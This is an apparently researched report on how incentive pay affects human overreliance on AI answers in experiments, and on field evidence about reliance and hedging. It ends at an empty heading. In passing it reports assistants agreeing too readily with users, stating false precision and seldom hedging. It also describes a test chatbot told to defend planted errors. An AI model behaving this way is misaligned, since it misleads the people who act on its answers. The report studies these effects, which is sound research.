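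Most bonuses depended on performance. One team paid 5 cents for each correctly labeled review. Another paid $5 on top of a $1 base to anyone who got more than 65 percent of the answers right, and a third picked one question at random and paid $1 if the answer was correct. A bonus for each correct answer makes every question worth some effort, but with a single target, people who are sure to reach it or sure to miss it earn nothing more by trying harder. Researchers rarely explained how they chose the amounts.

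Two of the main studies of uncertainty expressions paid no performance bonus. Kim and colleagues paid a flat $5 in their 2024 medical experiment. In *Rel-A.I.*, Zhou and colleagues relied on the game itself to motivate people, citing earlier research in which games encouraged careful work.

### What a check costs

Suppose a participant could earn $15 an hour on other tasks, or 25 cents a minute. Spending two minutes checking an answer then costs 50 cents in lost earnings. If a right answer earns a 5-cent bonus, and checking raises the chance of being right by 30 percentage points, the check brings in only 1.5 cents on average. In general, checking pays when:

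bonus × gain in accuracy > hourly earnings × hours spent checking

In this example, checking the AI's answer would be worth the participant's time only if it took less than four seconds or the bonus were at least $1.67. A participant who accepts the answer without checking may therefore be making a sound economic choice, even though an experimenter who sees only the wrong answer would call it overreliance.

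With a flat fee, the left side of the formula is zero, so a participant who cared only about money would never check anything. But people also check for other reasons. The no-AI group in Kim and colleagues' experiment still reported searching the internet for nearly every answer. They may have been curious, wanted to do the job properly, or worried about their approval ratings.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) measured how much people value an easier way to check an AI's suggestion. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. Some also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze, so a wrong path visibly went through a wall. Others saw the path written as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up..."), which took more effort to follow.

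In the last of five experiments, participants chose repeatedly between doing a maze without an explanation for a fixed reward and doing one with an explanation for a smaller reward. The researchers adjusted the smaller reward after each choice to find the point where participants had no preference. For mazes of medium difficulty, participants would give up about 1.9 cents more per maze for the highlighted path than for the written directions, which were harder to check. That difference is almost a fifth of the full 10-cent reward.

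### Experiments that changed the reward

Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied the bonus in their fourth experiment, in which 114 people on Prolific worked on large, difficult mazes. A right answer earned 1 cent on half of the mazes and 50 cents on the other half. Participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher.

This is expected given the size of the bonuses. The AI was right on about three-quarters of the mazes, so checking its answers perfectly could raise accuracy by only about 25 percentage points. At the study's base pay of $4 for 20 minutes, that gain was worth about 38 seconds of a person's time with the 50-cent bonus and less than one second with the 1-cent bonus.

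Making the check easier had a larger effect than raising the bonus fiftyfold. The paper's estimates appear to be on a log-odds scale. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 2.5 times as high with the low bonus as with the high one, and about 12 times as high without the highlighted path as with it. The highlighting was unusually helpful because it always exposed the AI's mistakes, which real explanations often don't. Each participant also saw only about two wrong suggestions at each bonus level. Everyone was offered both bonuses, so people may have tried less hard for 1 cent than they would have if they had never been offered 50 cents.

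A much larger experiment found no significant effect of a bonus for accuracy. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people on Mechanical Turk to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. Participants made a prediction, saw the model's and could then revise their own. Some received a flat $1.50, while others also earned 10 cents for each correct final answer, up to $4. The bonus made no significant difference to the agreement rate, the switch fraction or self-reported trust.

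One likely reason for the different results is that effort helps more with a maze, where participants can retrace the path, than with judging whether two strangers liked each other, where thinking longer doesn't reveal the answer. The bonus could also have helped without changing the overall agreement rate, if it led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

Yin and colleagues' experiment also comes closest to testing whether money changes how people respond to a signal of reliability. The researchers told some participants that the model had been 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent accurate in earlier tests. People followed the model more often when its stated accuracy was high, and there was no evidence that the bonus changed this effect. This is mildly reassuring for experiments that study hedges and pay participants a flat fee. But unlike a stated accuracy for the whole system,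 a hedge is a warning about a particular answer, which a person might then check.

### Stakes and the willingness to say "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues varied the stakes in three of their experiments on film questions, which they had chosen so that the AI's advice was nearly always wrong. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The others had no money at stake. Each person answered six questions. The table shows the results for people who had access to AI advice, without stakes and then with them:

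| Experiment | Times people asked for advice | Correct answers | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes explained once | 5.44 → 4.93 | 10% → 17% | 1% → 2% |
| Reminder before each question | 5.27 → 4.53 | 11% → 16% | 2% → 8% |
| Reminder, with advice shown automatically | Not applicable | 7% → 14% | 1% → 7% |

All of the changes were statistically significant except the rise from 1 to 2 percent in questions declined. Stakes made people somewhat more careful, but those with AI advice still declined far less often than people without it, who declined 21 to 41 percent of questions when money was at stake. Under the scoring rule, people with AI advice lost about 6 cents per question on average, while they would have lost nothing by declining every question.

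They had little way of knowing this. In the first of the three experiments, people with both AI advice and stakes rated their confidence at 73.5 on average, compared with 37.7 for people with stakes but no AI. If a rating of 73.5 meant a 73.5 percent chance of being right, answering was the better bet. Money can make people think harder about whether they know something, but it gives them no information about whether the AI is wrong.

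### When higher stakes don't help

Higher stakes can even coincide with more overreliance. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 people diagnose an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures, with recommendations from an AI that was right on 28 of the 40 cases. The low-stakes group expected a bonus of £1.50, which would shrink if they scored below 75 percent. The high-stakes group expected £4.50, which would shrink if they scored below 90 percent and disappear at 75. Johnson also told the high-stakes group that the disease was life-threatening and the low-stakes group that it was mild.

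With the AI's help, people in the high-stakes group took longer over their diagnoses but were no more accurate. They also ended up with the wrong answer more often when the AI was wrong. This is surprising because someone who copied every recommendation would have scored 70 percent and lost the whole £4.50. Johnson suggests that people who found it hard to check their own judgment may have deferred to the AI under pressure.

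The experiment was small. It also changed the money, the target and the story together, so it can't show which of them mattered. It is unclear whether the high stakes felt high to participants, because both groups gave the importance of the task a median rating of 5 out of 5. People who doubted they could reach even 75 percent had no financial reason to keep trying, although the bonus was three times as large.

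A bonus can also make people rely on the AI too little. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses meant to reduce overreliance cut average reliance on the AI from 0.505 to 0.130 when they applied regardless of the AI's confidence. When only some cases carried a bonus, reliance was 0.199 overall, with 0.101 on the cases with a bonus and 0.452 on the others. Both schemes also made people reject advice when the AI was better than they were.

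### Betting on the AI's answer

Researchers can let participants decide how much to risk instead of comparing two levels of pay. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants saw a question, a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then learned whether they had won. Each person did this 60 times, and average pay with bonuses was about $24 an hour.

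In the control group, the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether its answers were right throughout. After the first ten questions, a second group saw five wrong answers given with high confidence, and a third saw five right answers given with low confidence. The AI's confidence was then a good guide again for both groups. On these later questions, the control group won about 5.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 cents for the group that had seen confident wrong answers and 4.2 cents for the group that had seen low-confidence right answers. Low-confidence right answers therefore reduced earnings almost as much as confident wrong ones, whereas people in the similar capital cities game with Marvin recovered well after them.

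The researchers treat the size of a bet as a sign of trust in the AI. Participants who saw confident mistakes bet about 5 cents on average, compared with about 7 cents in the control group. But participants were betting on their own verdict, which could be that the AI was wrong. A large bet may therefore mean that someone was certain the AI had made a mistake, and a small one may mean that they were unsure.

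The bet doesn't reveal how likely a person thinks they are to be right, either. If p is that probability and b is the bet, then:

expected winnings = p × b − (1 − p) × b = b × (2p − 1)

Whenever p is above one half, the average winnings grow with the bet, so someone trying to maximize them would bet the full 10 cents whether they were 55 or 95 percent sure. The average bets were well below 10 cents, so people were probably avoiding risk or using the bet as a rough scale of confidence.

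Dhuliawala and colleagues first tried real trivia questions, but some participants looked up the answers to win more money. The researchers considered this misconduct and switched to invented questions that nobody could look up. This made the data cleaner, but it also prevented participants from checking answers, which is what a warning from an AI is supposed to encourage.

Participants' access to other chatbots now makes this problem worse. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers or decoding letters. At 25 cents per correct answer, every model would have earned more than it cost to run. The average profit on 20 attempts at a task ranged from $2.66 to $3.92 across models. A bonus for accuracy can therefore reward participants for giving the question to another AI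 as well as for thinking harder.

### Paying for honest reports of confidence

Researchers often want to know how likely a participant thinks it is that an answer is right, for example to see whether a hedge changed their belief. They can ask for a percentage, but participants lose nothing if they answer carelessly or overstate their confidence. A scoring rule turns the reported percentage into a payment. Under a proper scoring rule, people earn the most on average by reporting what they really believe.

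The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. With a maximum bonus of 10 cents, the payment could be:

bonus = 10 × (1 − (outcome − report)²)

The outcome is 1 if the answer turns out to be right and 0 if it is wrong, and the report is a number from 0 to 1. Suppose Farah thinks that an AI's answer is 70 percent likely to be right. The table compares the Brier bonus with a simpler scheme that pays 10 cents times the report if the answer is right, and 10 cents times one minus the report if it is wrong:

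| What Farah reports | Average bonus, simple scheme | Average bonus, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 cents | 7.5 cents |
| 70% | 5.8 cents | 7.9 cents |
| 80% | 6.2 cents | 7.8 cents |
| 100% | 7.0 cents | 7.0 cents |

The simple scheme rewards exaggeration, so Farah should claim to be certain. With the Brier score she does best by reporting 70 percent. This holds for any belief, because if p is the person's true belief and r is the report, the average bonus works out as:

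10 × (1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²)

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when r equals p.

In practice the incentive is weak near the honest answer, since reporting 80 percent instead of 70 costs Farah only a tenth of a cent. Participants who dislike risk may also move toward 50 percent, which pays 7.5 cents whatever happens. Most participants won't work out the best strategy from the formula. According to Kaur and colleagues, researchers who used a Brier-scored bonus explained in a tutorial that honest estimates would pay best, then tested whether participants had understood.

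A scoring rule measures participants' beliefs, not their reliance. Farah may honestly report 70 percent confidence in an answer and still use it because checking would take too long. Asking for both the percentage and the decision would help researchers tell whether participants misread a hedge or understood it and used the answer anyway.

### Can a bonus stand in for a medical or legal risk?

Researchers often offer bonuses to make an experiment more like real life. In Kaur and colleagues' review, 36 of the 97 papers described using pay for a particular purpose, usually this realism. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) defends the practice, arguing that relying on a system requires trust only when something is at risk, and that even a small bonus creates some risk. It cites evidence that small bonuses change how people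 play economic games online. People can also be motivated without money. When the paper's authors put up a leaderboard in a laboratory experiment, participants asked to play again without pay so they could climb it.

A small bonus can reproduce the real ratio of gains to losses. If a wrong answer about a medicine does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, an experiment can pay 1 cent for a right answer and deduct 9 cents for a wrong one. The threshold for relying on an answer is then the same as in the real case, so researchers can test whether people adjust their reliance to the stakes.

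The bonus can't reproduce fear, lasting injury or responsibility for somebody else, and it leaves out some of the reasons people check answers. A patient who takes the wrong dose may be harmed, and a lawyer who cites an invented case may face sanctions, so a two-minute check is worth the time. A participant earning a flat fee gains nothing from the same check. Experiments with little at stake may therefore make people look more careless about medical and legal answers than they would be with their own health or career at risk. Johnson's result is a reason not to assume this, since people under pressure might rely more on the AI. Yin and colleagues also warn that stakes might matter in life-or-death decisions even though they made no difference in speed dating.

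For less important questions, a flat fee may be fairly realistic. Someone who asks a chatbot which actor was in a film usually loses nothing if the answer is wrong, and wouldn't spend two minutes checking it. Even then, Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that their participants wanted the money, whereas people using an information system want the information.

### Penalties and promises

Taking money away for wrong answers makes mistakes feel more serious, because people tend to dislike losing an amount more than they like gaining it. In one scheme that Kaur and colleagues describe, a right final prediction earned 5 cents and a wrong one cost 2 cents. They warn that heavy penalties can pressure people and discourage them from taking part, and that researchers already have more power than the crowdworkers they pay. They consider fair base pay an ethical obligation whatever the bonus scheme.

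Researchers can protect participants by letting penalties reduce only the bonus. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) offered participants 10 cents for each correct prediction and told them they would still receive the full base payment if their bonus total fell below zero. This is fairer, but it weakens the penalty for people who are doing badly, because someone whose total is already far below zero has nothing more to lose and may as well guess. Starting everyone with a bonus large enough to cover the worst possible score avoids that problem but costs more.

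Some researchers announce a penalty and then don't apply it. Johnson paid all participants the full £4.50 and explained the deception afterward. Kaur and colleagues mention another experiment in which participants heard that at least the top half would get a $2 bonus, and then everyone got it. Nobody loses money this way, but crowdworkers take part in many studies. If they learn that researchers often don't carry out these threats, the threats will stop working, even for researchers who intend to carry them out.

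### What Kaur and colleagues propose

Kaur and colleagues want researchers to plan pay as deliberately as the rest of an experiment. In their five-step framework, researchers decide what the payment is meant to achieve, set a fair base rate, design any bonus, ask participants what they thought of the pay, and consider how it may have affected the results. Kaur and colleagues also provide a template for reporting these choices and a public collection of past payment schemes.

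Kaur and colleagues apply the framework to a published study of trip planning, which paid £8 an hour plus 20 pence for each accurate answer. Paying more for right answers when the AI was wrong would have discouraged people from accepting its advice blindly. The researchers decide against this because the study was meant to measure how people rely on AI, and the bonus would have trained participants to rely on it differently. Similarly, if participants in an experiment on hedges earn extra for catching the AI's mistakes, a hedge becomes a clue to where they can earn the bonus, and its effect will probably be larger than it would be for an ordinary user.

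The framework should make studies easier to compare, but Kaur and colleagues haven't tested whether it leads to better results. Their template also omits how long a check takes and how much it improves accuracy, which readers need to know to judge whether a participant should have checked an answer. Researchers could estimate both by asking a separate group to check every answer and timing the checks. They could then set a bonus that makes checking worthwhile for hedged answers but not for plain ones, and see whether participants treat the two differently.

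## What is known about reliance on assistants in everyday use?

Evidence about everyday use of AI assistants comes from browsing records, conversation logs and workplace trials. Each captures a different act, such as opening a source, asking a follow-up question or changing a prescription, and most of these acts are only loosely related to whether someone relied on an answer.

### Opening the sources

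Browsing records show whether people opened the sources that an AI system cited. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) describes 900 adults in the United States who let researchers track their browsing in March 2025. They made 68,879 unique Google searches, and about 18 percent produced an AI Overview, a summary with cited sources. People clicked on a cited source in 1 percent of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits when there was a summary and 15 percent when there wasn't. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 16 percent of visits to pages without one.

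The summary may not explain all of this, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search than others. They appeared for 53 percent of searches with ten or more words but only 8 percent of searches with one or two. Someone who types a full question may only want a fact, while someone who types their bank's name wants to visit its website. A follow-up analysis, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), adjusted for the length and form of each search and for differences between people. The gaps remained, though the gap in clicking was smaller for longer searches. Chapekis and colleagues still don't claim the summaries caused the gaps. They also had to rerun the searches in April to find out which produced a summary, so they will have misclassified some of the pages people saw in March.

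An experiment has since shown that Google's AI summaries reduce clicking. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, had 1,065 people in the United States install a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. On searches that triggered a summary, people clicked ordinary results 0.61 times per search when the summary was hidden and 0.38 times when it was visible, a drop of 38 percent. On searches that triggered no summary, the two groups clicked about equally often. Agarwal and Sen report in a later article that links inside the summaries attracted only about 8 percent of all clicks. People with hidden summaries rated their searches about as highly as everyone else did.

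Both studies give only indirect evidence of reliance, which is that some people didn't open a link to check the summary. Those people may have relied on it, but they may also have known the answer already, checked it elsewhere or given up. People who opened a link weren't always checking the summary either, since some people click because they want to read more. Neither study recorded whether the summaries were right, so their data can't be used to estimate how often people accepted a wrong one.

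The records cast doubt on what people say about their own habits. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment on clarifying questions, 143 of the 180 participants said that they always or often compared options and checked details when using AI in daily life. Some of that checking may not involve links, but in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment there was a similar gap between the sources people said they had read and the links they had clicked.

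### What conversation logs record

A company that runs a chatbot can see what people write after they get an answer. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. An AI model classified them by whether the user showed behaviors such as checking facts or questioning Claude's reasoning. In 85.7 percent of the conversations, people built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one and moving on. These conversations were 5.6 times as likely as the rest to include a user questioning Claude's reasoning, a difference of 14.7 percentage points according to Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index*. The ratio and the difference together imply that people questioned the reasoning in about 18 percent of the conversations where they built on earlier replies and about 3 percent of the others.

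The 85.7 percent figure probably overstates how careful users are, because Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges. The sample therefore excludes conversations in which someone asked one question, took the answer and left, which is the simplest way to rely on a chatbot.

In 12.3 percent of the conversations, Claude produced output such as a document or code. Users gave more detailed instructions in these conversations but were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points), question the reasoning (3.1 points) or point out missing context (5.2 points). They may have been less careful because the result looked polished, but Anthropic points out that facts may matter less in some of these tasks and that users may have tested the result elsewhere, for example by running the code. Only the first explanation suggests overreliance, and researchers can't tell from the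 logs which is right.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025. They looked for signs that users had adopted false beliefs or taken actions that didn't reflect their own values after talking to Claude. Some users, for example, had sent a message that Claude drafted and later regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". The study found signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations (about 720) and of such actions in 0.018 percent (about 270).

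These percentages are not rates of overreliance. Sharma and colleagues consider them a lower bound, because people who act on bad advice may never come back to say so. The study looked for serious distortions, so it would probably not count someone who copied a slightly wrong date into an essay. About 40 percent of the conversations were about software development, where these problems were rare.

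The study suggests where hedges might help. Claude most often risked distorting a user's beliefs by agreeing too readily, and next most often by false precision, meaning specific claims about things that nobody could know. Many of the distortions concerned what another person was thinking, a subject on which an assistant should nearly always express doubt. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion. A company that judged hedges by user ratings might therefore remove some of the most useful ones.

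Logs alone can't show how much people rely on an assistant. Suppose Grace asks whether she needs a visa for a short trip, reads that she doesn't, and closes the chat. She may have already known that, in which case the answer changed nothing, or she may call the embassy to check, or book a flight immediately. The log would look the same in every case. It might not show whether the answer was right either, since that depends on Grace's nationality, which she may not have mentioned. Another AI model could grade the answer, but it might make the same mistake.

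### Acting on advice in a clinic

Workplace trials can fill some of these gaps, because professionals often have to record what they decided. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a trial of 9,691 patients, held between April and July 2025 in 16 Kenyan clinics run by Penda Health. The researchers randomly gave 52 of 103 clinical officers (clinicians with a three-year diploma) access to AI Consult. This tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to review the officers' notes as they worked, and showed a red alert when it identified something as incorrect or harmful.

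Medical experts reviewed 1,000 of these red alerts. They judged whether the advice was good and whether the officer had followed it:

| Experts' rating of the advice | Alerts | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 | 180 | 532 | 206 |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | 9 | 16 | 17 |

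The officers followed at least part of the good advice 78 percent of the time and at least part of the bad advice 60 percent of the time, so they seem to have been somewhat able to tell the two apart. But they fully followed about a fifth of each. The figures for bad advice are rough because they come from only 42 cases.

Underreliance was much more common than overreliance. The officers ignored good advice 206 times and followed bad advice, fully or partly, 25 times. The experts considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified, and in 701 of these the officer had followed the advice only partly or not at all. Most experiments on hedging focus on overreliance, but adding more expressions of doubt to these alerts could have made the officers' decisions worse.

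In a story carried by Michigan Public (2026), one officer, Njeri, described hearing a whoosh in an infant's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect. She credited the tool with helping her catch something she would otherwise have missed. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis. Her account covers what she would have done without the AI, what she did, and whether it was right, which chat logs usually don't show. But it is a single case, and reporters are more likely to hear about cases that end well.

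Across the whole trial, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favored the tool but was not statistically significant. An earlier study of nearly 40,000 visits to Penda clinics had found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*. Both results could be right, since many patients recover within two weeks even if their treatment was not ideal. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference in rarer outcomes, such as hospitalization and death, would take more than 100,000 patients.

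The trial provides unusually good evidence about reliance but little about hedging, because the researchers varied who had the tool, not how the alerts expressed confidence. A red alert also differs from a hedge in that it warns clinicians about their own decision rather than about the AI's answer.

### Signs of overreliance in behavior

Researchers have also looked for signs of overreliance in how people work with a chatbot. Such signs could help identify overreliance when nobody knows whether the chatbot's answers are right. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, describes an experiment with 77 people from two universities. The participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarized a scientific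 article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They used a chatbot based on GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to make plausible mistakes, such as saying that matches were crucial on the moon.

The researchers measured overreliance by how far these mistakes affected the finished work. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. Software then grouped similar stretches of activity, each 10 to 60 seconds long, and the researchers looked for groups in which overreliance was especially high or low. They found five patterns:

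| Behavior | Task | Low overreliance | High overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs |
| Reading the task first | Article, trip | Read carefully at the start | Pattern did not appear |
| Returning to the chatbot | Survival items | Read its answer, then ranked several items alone | Went back to it for each item |
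| Editing | Article | Made small changes in specific places | Scrolled quickly and pasted long passages |
| Pausing before a question | Survival items | Pattern did not appear | Hesitated, asked a follow-up question, then accepted the answer |

The last pattern makes the log studies harder to interpret, because Anthropic counts questioning Claude's reasoning as a good sign. In this experiment, some people asked sensible questions, such as "But there is no air on the moon?", and still accepted the wrong answer. One wrote that the chatbot "convinced me". But the pattern came from only nine people, and the researchers had told the chatbot to defend its mistakes, while a real assistant might have corrected itself.

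These behaviors are better understood as signs of low scrutiny than of overreliance. Pasting a paragraph without reading it closely looks the same whether the paragraph is right or wrong, and it led to errors here because the researchers had planted them. With an assistant that is nearly always right, pasting this way might be a reasonable way to save time. Participants had only 15 minutes per task and were told to use the chatbot, so some may have copied because they were in a hurry. Each pattern appeared in only one or two of the tasks, and Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance.

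A chatbot company could record some of these signs, such as follow-up questions and copying from the chat window, but not what users do after pasting the text into another program. A company whose assistant works inside a document editor could record more. Liu and colleagues suggest that such a system could highlight names and numbers as people paste them and show how confident it is in each, so people would see the uncertainty just before using the answer.

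### How often do assistants hedge?

Hedges can affect everyday reliance only if people see them. The 2023 models seldom expressed doubt in their exam answers unless asked. Newer models, up to GPT-5.5, used general hedges less than 1 percent of the time in Poelitz and colleagues' block puzzle. People don't usually ask assistants to place blocks, so the rate may differ in everyday use.

Other recent work also describes assistants hedging little, but doesn't measure how often they hedge. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) names training for helpfulness as one cause of overconfident answers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which models hedged little because they favored helpful and decisive answers. It also cites a study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when people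 may most need to know how certain an answer is. Chapekis and colleagues mention an examination of Google searches about pregnancy and baby care in which AI Overviews often lacked medical warnings. Hedges therefore still seem uncommon, but these findings don't show how often the assistants of late 2026 hedge in ordinary conversations.

Most people probably see an assistant's default behavior. In Anthropic's sample, users told Claude how they wanted it to interact with them in only 30 percent of conversations, and not all of those instructions would have concerned uncertainty.

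A low rate of hedging limits how much hedges can protect users. Suppose 100 of an assistant's 1,000 answers are wrong and it hedges 50 answers. Even if all 50 hedged answers are wrong, the other 50 wrong answers carry no warning. For others to judge whether the hedges are useful, a company would need to publish how often its assistant hedges and how often its hedged and unhedged answers are right.

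### What a live test could measure

None of these studies of real use randomly varied how an assistant expressed uncertainty. Agarwal and Sen varied whether people saw a summary, and the Kenyan trial varied whether clinical officers had the tool. Companies may have tested hedges privately, and they are well placed to do so because they control the wording and have many users.

In such a test, a company could randomly assign some users to an assistant that hedges its less certain answers and others to one that gives the same answers without hedges. It could compare how often each group opened sources, asked follow-up questions or copied the text. Randomizing by user rather than by answer would also show whether hedging some answers changes how people treat the unhedged ones.

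The test would need many users because some of these acts are rare. If people open a cited source in 1 percent of visits and a hedge raises that to 1.5 percent, detecting the difference would take about 7,700 visits in each group by a standard calculation, even if every visit comes from a different person. That is far more than most laboratory experiments can collect, but very few for a popular assistant.

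Clicks would still not show whether people had relied on the right answers. Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, proposes calculating overreliance and similar measures from records of use. One of these, the reliance slope, measures how strongly acceptance depends on whether the AI is right. In the Kenyan clinics, acceptance rates for right and wrong advice differed by about 18 percentage points if partly following the advice counts as acceptance, but hardly at all if only fully following it counts.

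These measures require someone to establish which advice was right, and some also require the person's first decision. AI Consult could respond to a diagnosis or treatment that the officer had already entered, but a chatbot user usually hasn't recorded any decision. A company could instead ask a small random sample of users for their own answer before the chatbot responds, then ask them a few days later whether they checked the chatbot's answer and what they did with it. Specialists could grade those chatbot answers. Users' reports would contain errors. Asking for a first guess could also change users' behavior, so the company should keep a comparison group that isn't asked. It would have to wait for mistakes to occur naturally, since planting false answers about visas or medicines in a live product could hurt people who relied on them.

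## Do laboratory results predict behavior outside the laboratory?

Suppose a company reads about an experiment in which the phrase "I'm not sure, but" made participants accept fewer AI answers, and it is deciding whether its own assistant should use the phrase. The experiment could support three claims. The weakest is that a hedge can change what people do. A stronger claim is that hedges would also lower reliance among the company's users. The strongest is that the effect would be about the same size, so a drop of 6 percentage points in the experiment would mean a drop of about 6 points in the product.

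### What an artificial experiment can show

The psychologist Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983). He argued that critics often fault an experiment for not generalizing to real life when the researchers never meant it to. An experiment may test whether something can happen, or whether a theory correctly predicts what happens in the laboratory. The artificial setting can even make a result more convincing if the effect appears under conditions that should prevent it.

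In a 1968 memory experiment, for example, Dallett and Wilcox had some people study lists of words with their heads inside an oddly shaped box of flashing colored lights. People remembered the words best when they studied and recalled them under the same conditions. Nobody normally studies in such a box, but the experiment tested whether surroundings help memory in general. In 1975, Godden and Baddeley found the same pattern in scuba divers, who recalled words they had learned underwater better when they were underwater again.

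Kim and colleagues' medical experiment and the trivia games with Marvin meet Mook's standard because they showed that wording can change whether people use an answer.

Laboratory results alone are not enough to support advice about a product or a law. *Unjustified generalization* argues that researchers who generalize from the laboratory to the field must also show that the laboratory task captures the relevant psychology of the real situation. Its example is stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse on a test when something reminds them of a negative stereotype about their group. The effect seems to shrink as experiments become more like real high-stakes tests. For experiments on hedges, researchers would need to show that pressing "rely" in a game involves the same thinking as acting on an answer to one's own question.

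Kim and colleagues are careful about generalizing beyond the laboratory. They take their results as evidence that wording matters, and advise companies to test hedges on their own users before release. They also advise regulators against blanket requirements until there is more research.

### How often do effects carry over?

Psychologists have compared laboratory and field results on many other subjects. In 1999, Craig Anderson and two colleagues published 38 such comparisons and concluded that laboratory results predicted field results well. Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, did the same with 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Each comparison was between the average effect in the laboratory and the average effect in the field or in more realistic conditions.

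With one possible outlier excluded, the correlation between laboratory and field effects was 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none. Effects that were larger in the laboratory tended to be larger in the field. But the result depended heavily on industrial-organizational psychology, which studies people at work; without it, the correlation was 0.55.

The direction of the effect reversed in 30 of 215 comparisons, or 14 percent. Reversals were much more common in social psychology (26 percent) than in research on work (3 percent). They were also more common for small effects:

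| Size of the laboratory effect | Correlation with the field effect | Reversed in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.47 | 22.7% |
| Medium | 0.56 | 6.1% |
| Large | 0.83 | 2.6% |

Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, since an effect close to zero can easily come out positive in one set of studies and negative in another.

Laboratory results predicted the direction of field effects better than their size. On average, laboratory effects were no larger than field effects, because the overestimates and underestimates canceled out. But for a single research topic, the gap between the two was typically about as big as the average effect.

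The effects in the hedging experiments fall at both ends of this table. On the scale Mitchell used, the difference between confident and doubtful phrases in the first Marvin game is roughly 0.8, which is very large. The drop in agreement from first-person hedges in the medical experiment is about 0.07, which is small. If hedging follows the general pattern, people outside the laboratory will almost certainly rely less on an answer that sounds very doubtful than on one that sounds certain. It is less certain that adding "I'm not sure, but" to a full answer will even shift reliance in the same direction everywhere. The direction has already varied between experiments, since the word highlighting that Villavicencio and colleagues tested raised agreement.

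A single laboratory experiment probably predicts behavior outside the laboratory less well than Mitchell's figures indicate. The figures compare averages over many studies, which reduce the effect of each study's peculiarities, and they cover only subjects that researchers found worth studying repeatedly.

### Effects that shrink in large programs

Selective publication can also make effect sizes misleading. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) studied nudges, which, like hedges, change how a choice is presented without forbidding anything or altering the financial incentives much. They obtained records of every trial, whether or not it had worked, from two teams that run nudges for American governments. One nudge was a postcard encouraging people to repair their homes. In total, 126 trials with more than 23 million people met the criteria for the analysis.

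The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in 26 papers from academic journals and by 1.4 points in the government trials.

Much of the gap comes from small samples combined with selective publication. The typical published nudge had 484 people in its group, compared with about 10,000 for the typical government nudge. With 484 people, a trial could reliably detect only effects of about 6 points or more. If the true effect is 2 points, the result of such a trial will usually not be significant, and will be significant only when chance makes the effect look much bigger. If researchers mostly write up the significant results, the published average will be far too high. In the 2022 version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

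These results mislead people who know the published research. When DellaVigna and Linos asked for predictions of the effect in the government trials, the median guess was 4 points. People who ran nudges professionally guessed 1.95, which was much closer to the actual effect.

Dividing every hedging result by six would be a mistake. Kim and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data and reported the results that were not significant, so they had less room to select favorable results. But registering one experiment doesn't show how many other teams tested hedges, found nothing and didn't publish. With about 100 people in each group, a barely significant effect of 6 points is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate.

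### Why AI assistants may not follow the pattern

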